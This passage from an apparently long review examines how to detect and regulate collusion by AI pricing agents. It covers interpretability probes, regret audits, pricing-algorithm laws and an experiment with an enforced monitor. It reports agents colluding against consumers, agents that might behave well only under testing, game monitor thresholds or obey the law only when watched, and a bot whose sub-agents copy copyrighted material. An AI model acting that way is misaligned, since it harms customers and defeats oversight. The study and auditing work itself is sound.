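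In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman gave no agent instructions to collude, but trained some copies of the model on earlier colluders' replies, with the instructions removed. In a pilot, these copies voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, while copies trained on honest coordinators' replies never did. The retrained probe separated the two kinds of copy with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe with 0.93. Both still worked on messages written before any colluding copy had publicly argued for the wrong option. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have been detecting the colluders' style of reply rather than their goal.

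They also tested whether the pattern affects what agents do. Erasing the retrained probe's pattern from the colluders' activations reduced successful collusion from 41% of attempts to 26%, while erasing a random pattern made no such difference. But adding the pattern to refusers did not make them collude, even at a strength that garbled their writing. The pattern therefore contributes to collusion but is not enough to produce it. In Sokoban, by contrast, adding a few patterns was usually enough to make the program follow the new route.

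On the task in which agents check each other's work, the retrained probe did no better than guessing. A program that counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed their arrangement openly. Rose and colleagues had found an admission of collusion in only two of 229 cases, but they searched the agents' reflections and stated reasons for their verdicts, not the messages between agents. An auditor looking for this kind of collusion would do better to read the messages.

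### How the experiments compare

The table compares each experiment with the conditions for an internal test.

| | Readable before the act | Changing it changes the act | Distinct from instructions or refusal | Works on new cases | Depends on the other's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sokoban plans** | Yes | Yes | No instructions involved | Yes, on new levels | Single agent |
| **Rhyme planning** | Yes, about ten tokens ahead | Some influence | Not tested | Unclear | Single agent |
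| **Intended words** | Planted, not read | Changes the report only | Partly, through timing | Yes, with random words | Single agent |
| **NARCBench probe** | Scored after the vote | Not tested | No | Partly | Not tested |
| **Retrained probe** | Yes | Erasing it does, adding it does not | Mostly no | Yes for trained-in goals, no for unprompted collusion | Not tested |
| **Decision probe** | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Yes, on new scenarios | Not tested |

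The last column is the weakest. NARCBench and its successor test for groups, but apply their probes to one agent at a time. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, a probe flagged every "colluder" that had no partner, so it cannot have been detecting an agreement. One of Rose and colleagues' methods compares agents by measuring how similar their activations are, but the similarity could be mere correlation, as when two copies of a model process the same text.

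### Can internal readings stand on their own?

Friedman and Duede think this kind of research often starts in the wrong place. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that researchers have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but that perfect access to the models' internals makes up for this. Friedman and Duede reply that researchers can't identify a state through access alone, because different mental states can produce similar probe results.

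Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, in Bratman's sense of treating it as settled for some purpose. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Either state could guide what she says, so a probe trained on her speeches might not separate them. Telling them apart would require testing whether her attitude follows the evidence or changes with what is at stake. Similarly, a pattern that appears inside shop A's agent whenever it holds its price could be an intention to hold the price, a prediction that the price will stay the same, or a memory of the owner's instructions.

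Friedman and Duede take another example from neuroscience, involving fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had been studying the fish's brains with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, but think that studies of behaviour across many situations should guide their use.

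The NARCBench probe no longer looked like a detector of collusion once Mohsin and Rahman tried it on agents that had the same instructions but behaved differently.

But the best internal tests already use behaviour in this way. Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the program went on to do, and the decision probe learned from agents' votes and private replies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with interventions on a model's internal states. Behaviour alone can mislead, because a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. Reading information from a model's activations shows only that it is there, so researchers test whether the model uses it by erasing it and checking whether behaviour changes. When other researchers erased information about singular and plural from a language model,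 the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine the two kinds of evidence to study an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid.

Internal readings are most valuable when behaviour shows little. In 57% of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even the best possible reading of the members' public positions would have caught none of these attempts. The retrained probe caught 77% of them, though largely by detecting the instructions.

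Friedman and Duede are right that we need behavioural evidence to establish what an internal state means, and that evidence covers only the situations someone has tested. If a probe was trained to detect collusion in a committee, its output may mean something else, or nothing, in a market. For now, that is a good reason not to use a ready-made collusion probe on pricing agents.

An auditor with access to the agent's activations could instead build a probe for that particular agent. (If the agent runs on a closed model, only the company that provides the model has this access.) The training examples would come from the restarts described earlier, in which shop B's agent either stands by the deal or withdraws from it without changing its price. The auditor could train the probe to identify which of the two happened, using the activations of shop A's agent just before it sets its price. To check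 that the probe has not merely learned the wording, the auditor would test it on new phrasings, and on messages in which B accepts or withdraws from something unrelated, such as a shared delivery van.

The auditor would then leave B's acceptance in the record but change the activations in A's agent to the pattern that represents a withdrawal. If the agent now undercuts, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, its high price depended on its representation of B's assent.

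## Rules that work without proof of an AI's state of mind

An authority does not need to examine an agent's activations to apply a rule that makes the agent's state of mind irrelevant.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for rules that don't require proof of an AI's state of mind. Many laws make liability depend on intent. If AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, people might escape liability by leaving the harmful act to a program. Ayres and Balkin would treat the program as a risky agent that acts for somebody, and hold the people who design, deploy and use it to objective standards. The law could presume that these people intend the foreseeable results of what they do, require reasonable care from them, or make them pay for the harm however careful they were.

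Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States has to prove "actual malice", and nobody can prove that about a chatbot that invents a scandal. They point out that the malice rule exists to protect people's freedom to discuss public issues. A program has no such freedom and cannot be frightened into silence. They would compare the chatbot to a defective product and give everyone in the chain of production a reason to reduce the risk, for example by adding filters. In copyright, they would give a company a defence if it had taken a required set of precautions, even if some of its program's output infringed.

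Their presumption about foreseeable results resembles those that the British Parliament and the US Supreme Court rejected for criminal trials, so the approach suits civil law better. The approach also needs a definition of the harm. Tacit collusion is lawful in the United States, so the owner of shop A cannot tell from a duty of reasonable care alone what to prevent.

### Wrongs that depend on purpose

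Some acts are wrong only because of their purpose, so an objective standard has to test for something other than purpose. Suppose a regulator replaced the ban on spoofing with a ban on cancelling more than 90% of orders. Honest traders in a fast-moving market would break the rule, while a spoofer who cancelled 80% would comply. A ban on matching prices would also punish two shops that raised their prices because their costs rose on the same day. A duty of care can instead miss deliberate wrongdoing, since an owner who wants to fix prices might buy a program that passes every required check.

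Ayres and Balkin can answer the last case because they deny intentions only to the program, so a court can still punish an owner who meant to fix prices. The objection is harder to answer when an act is wrong only if done for a certain purpose, and no person had that purpose. Lawmakers must then either allow the act or prohibit some observable pattern that usually accompanies the purpose, even though that rule will sometimes be wrong.

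### Banning reward-punishment schemes

Harrington would prohibit pricing algorithms that contain a reward-punishment scheme, because an inspector can look for such a scheme in a program but not in a manager's mind. A firm would be liable for using such an algorithm, even without proof of an agreement.

In a market with only two prices, the rule could let a program charge either price but forbid it to base its choice on its rival's last price. An inspector would give shop A's program each of the four combinations of the two shops' last prices. A program with the harsh scheme prices high if both shops priced high, and low if only A did, so it breaks the rule. A program that always prices high complies, although its customers pay just as much.

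Harrington does not recommend this simple rule for real markets, where a shop may need its rivals' prices to estimate demand. He proposes a research programme to find a better one. Researchers would let programs learn in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then ban those properties and run the simulations again to see whether prices fell. To judge a proposed ban, Harrington uses a likelihood ratio:

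likelihood ratio = P(banned, if collusive) / P(banned, if competitive)

Suppose a ban covers 90% of collusive programs and 30% of competitive ones, a ratio of 3. If 10 of 100 programs are collusive, the ban covers 9 collusive programs and 27 competitive ones. Three quarters of the firms it affects would have done nothing harmful, so a useful ban needs a much higher ratio.

Harrington is optimistic about finding one. Programs help firms estimate demand, respond quickly to market changes and tailor prices to customers, none of which requires influencing a rival's future prices. But one common response, cutting prices whenever a rival does, is hard to classify because the firm is both competing for customers and punishing the rival.

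An inspector can read a Q-learner's table but not the strategy of a large neural network, so Harrington expects to rely mostly on feeding programs inputs and recording the prices they set. The inspector would change only the rivals' prices and repeat this across a representative range of costs and demand. Given Epivent and Lambin's results, the inputs should include price rises as well as cuts. A program that is still learning may have changed since it set last year's prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) also warn in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a program could behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in the emissions scandal. A language-model agent's inputs also include its instructions and notes.

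Harrington thinks the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce such a ban under section 5 of its founding act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". In cartel cases, the Commission has mostly used this section against invitations to collude that nobody is known to have accepted.

### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang would audit the prices and sales that a program records while it is in use. A seller passes if it has come close to the best response to the prices its rivals actually charged. Their measure of the shortfall is calibrated regret, the average amount per round that the seller could have gained by consistently replacing its prices with better ones:

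regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*(σ(*p*)) − *u*(*p*)]

Here *p* is the price the seller charged in a round, *u* is the seller's profit in that round with the rivals' prices unchanged, and *T* is the number of rounds. The symbol σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge $9 whenever you charged $10".

Suppose shops A and B have both priced high in every round. If A had priced low instead and B's prices had stayed the same, A would have earned 14 a round rather than 10. A's regret is 4, and so is B's. If both have instead priced low in every round, switching to the high price would have cut A's profit from 6 to 2. The best replacement rule then changes nothing, so regret is 0.

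Regret can be much smaller in less extreme markets. Hartline, Long and Zhang describe two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, whose buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. Under their assumptions about demand, the first seller earns about 0.171 a round at the collusive prices and could have earned 0.177 by charging 0.52. Its regret is the difference, 0.006, or 4% of its profit. The second seller's regret is about 0.009, or 8%. An auditor would need a lot of sales data to measure differences this small.

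A simpler audit would compare a seller's profit with what its best *single* price would have earned, but a well-informed seller could pass it while colluding. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. This earns slightly more than any single price would, so the simpler audit finds no regret. The seller would have earned even more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret detects this. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the simpler audit can fail even when neither seller has private information, because one seller can lead a rival with a certain type of learning program into charging high prices while both still pass.

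To calculate regret, the auditor must estimate what shop A would have sold at prices it did not charge. The 2024 audit requires A's program to try every price occasionally and record the probability of choosing each one. If the program charges $7 with a probability of 1%, the auditor multiplies the sales from each $7 round by 100. The 2025 version lets a seller avoid some prices, but the auditor then assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. The seller passes only if that regret is low.

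The audit is designed to clear sellers whose prices move together for ordinary reasons, such as hotels in a business district that all charge more during the week. It can also clear colluders who act as if their costs were higher than they are. Suppose a book costs shop A $5. A sells two copies at $10 each and makes a profit of $10, but by undercutting it could have sold seven at $7 each and made $14. If the auditor accepts a cost of $6, the profits appear to be $8 at the high price and $7 at the lower one, so the regret disappears. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same effect with Q-learners that had reached collusive prices. The Q-learners failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range for their costs, but had low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. An auditor therefore has to investigate which costs are reasonable for the market.

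Failing the audit does not show why a seller priced high. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also compares A's alternatives while holding B's price fixed, and a regret of 4 satisfies this part of the definition. But a strategist, a seller acting from habit and a program that never learned to undercut would all have a regret of 4.

Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that a seller who fails the test may not have colluded. They would still require every pricing program to pass it, because programmers already know how to write programs that keep regret low whatever their rivals do. That is a good reason to set a product standard, but a poor reason to convict anybody of price fixing. The standard would also be stricter than the present law. If B follows the harsh scheme, pricing high is A's best long-term course, worth 100 against 68. A human manager may lawfully take that course, but a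 program that took it would fail the test.

### Using the program's traits as evidence about people

Neither the ban nor the audit identifies which person was at fault. Mukherjee and Chang try to do so with a framework they call "operational agency", which a court would apply after the harm. The court would examine three traits of the AI system:

- how goal-directed it is, as a proxy for intent;
- how it predicts outcomes, as a proxy for foresight;
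- what safeguards it has, as a proxy for the standard of care.

It would then draw a graph of how the developers, deployers, users and programs influenced one another, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the people.

To illustrate the problem, Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the programs. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can reply that CreatorBot has plenty of lawful uses.

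Under the framework, the court can ask better questions, such as whether the developer let CreatorBot launch other programs without limits on what they could copy. In the shops example, it could ask who gave A's agent a channel to B's agent and why nothing blocked messages about prices.

The safeguards are the most convincing of the three proxies, because a person usually chose them or failed to. A system's goal is less convincing, because it is evidence of human intent only if somebody gave the system that goal, or knew about it and left it in place. A Q-learner, for example, may be strongly directed towards a high price that neither its developer nor its owner wanted or expected.

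### Agents that must obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025) would put legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their owners tell them to. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which serves its owner loyally and obeys the law only when that helps its owner, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

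The proposal concerns future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. The case for it is strongest in government work, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being sued afterwards. Anyone who wanted to use an agent there might first have to show that it follows the law. The agents would not have to obey every minor rule, and could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal.

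Giving an agent legal duties brings back the mental elements that objective standards avoid. An agent with a duty not to spoof must track whether it intends to cancel its own order, and one with a duty not to fix prices must recognise when a friendly reply to a competitor would amount to acceptance. A law-following agent and a henchman also differ in their reasons. Both would turn down B's offer if they knew a regulator was reading their messages. To tell them apart, a tester would have to convince the agent that nobody could ever discover the deal.

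Even a law-abiding agent might not help shop A's customers. It would refuse a deal with B's agent, but in the United States it could lawfully keep its price high and punish B for undercutting.

### The law on pricing algorithms

California and New York have passed laws on pricing software that treat agreement differently. The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitors' data to influence a price. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price it recommends. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*.

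Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains that an earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped this ban. As enacted, the first prohibition still requires a conspiracy. The coercion rule does not, but it requires one person to pressure another, so two shops that each train their own Q-learner would break neither rule.

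California did make it easier to start a case. A plaintiff now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action, but must still prove the conspiracy later. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1776* (2026), an analysis of a further bill, explains that the state's antitrust act covers only two or more parties acting together. That bill would extend the act to single firms with market power.

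PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that drivers in California brought a proposed class action in June 2026 against fuel sellers including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP. The plaintiffs allege that the sellers handed confidential data and pricing decisions to a company called Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. Like the earlier cases about shared software, this one concerns the firms' choices rather than a program's intent.

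New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. If a landlord "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents based on such a recommendation, the law counts this as an unlawful agreement. Nobody has to show that the landlords were in contact or accepted a plan. The law took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025).

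New York therefore replaces the elements of an agreement that are hardest to prove with facts about the software, and the only state of mind that matters is the landlord's. However, the law may also forbid software that would have lowered rents. Hartline, Wang and Zhang criticize San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting for the same reason.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's direction or control. A firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by arguing that an algorithm chose the price. This rule attributes the algorithm's conduct to the firm, but an authority still has to prove the agreement or concerted practice.

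### A written rule and an enforced one

A legal rule does little if the agents ignore it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule that agents could only read with one that a monitoring program enforced. In each run, two language-model agents acted as firms in a Cournot market. Each chose how much of two products to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The firms could not exchange messages, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product.

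Each of the three conditions had 90 runs. In the first, the firms had no rule. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a simple program, not a language model, monitored the firms' output for signs of market division. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn credits for returning to competitive behaviour.

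The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was, compared with the competitive outcome.

| | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score, all runs** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms** | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
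| **Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms** | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The enforced rule reduced the score for all six combinations of models. A written ban is unreliable, but it can help. The written rule seemed to help with Grok, but the GPT firms divided the market more with it than without it. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the sellers' prices fell below the competitive level.

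Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of enforcement with a condition for deterrence:

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. Each shop gains 10 − 6 = 4 a round by colluding. If a monitor catches them a quarter of the time, the sanction must cost each shop at least 16. An authority can set such a sanction without knowing what the agents intend.

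The experiment does not show that the fines alone caused the effect. Firms under the enforced rule also received a notice every round about what the program was monitoring, their current status and how to recover it. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The program also penalised the same market patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than collusion in general. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

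The firms did not always obey. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Cahyono's agents also colluded less, but did not stop, when they faced a penalty and an audit message. This kind of enforcement has to continue as long as the agents are in use.

### What each task requires

An overseer needs to know much less about an agent to lower prices than to prove a conspiracy. Somebody with access to the necessary records or programs could run the tests in the table now.

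| Task | What the overseer must establish | Test available now |
|---|---|---|
| **Prove an agreement between agents** | Contact, awareness, acceptance, attribution | Read the messages and access logs |
| **Prove a concerted practice in the EU** | Contact, awareness, effect on conduct (presumed), attribution | Read the logs, then rerun the agent without the message |
| **Prove a wrong that depends on purpose, such as spoofing** | Aim, and the purpose or knowledge of a person if the charge is criminal | Guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes course; not yet validated for use in court |
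| **Enforce a ban on reward-punishment schemes** | How the program responds to rivals' prices | Feed it price cuts and rises, with its usual instructions and notes |
| **Enforce a competitive pricing standard** | Low regret at a reasonable cost; no mental element | Regret audit of prices and sales |
| **Apply New York's rent law** | What the software does, and the landlord's knowledge or recklessness | Inspect the software's data sources and the landlord's records |
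| **Decide whether an owner or developer was careless** | Foreseeable harm, missing safeguards | Review the instructions, tools and tests before release |
| **Predict what an agent will charge next** | Aim, commitment, dependence on the rival | Restart saved histories under changed conditions |
| **Choose a repair** | Which part of the system keeps the price high | Change the notes, instructions and model one at a time; retrain a Q-learner against a rival that does not react |
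| **Restrain agents while they run** | A harmful pattern in the market; no mental element | Automatic monitoring with sanctions, so far tested only in simulation |
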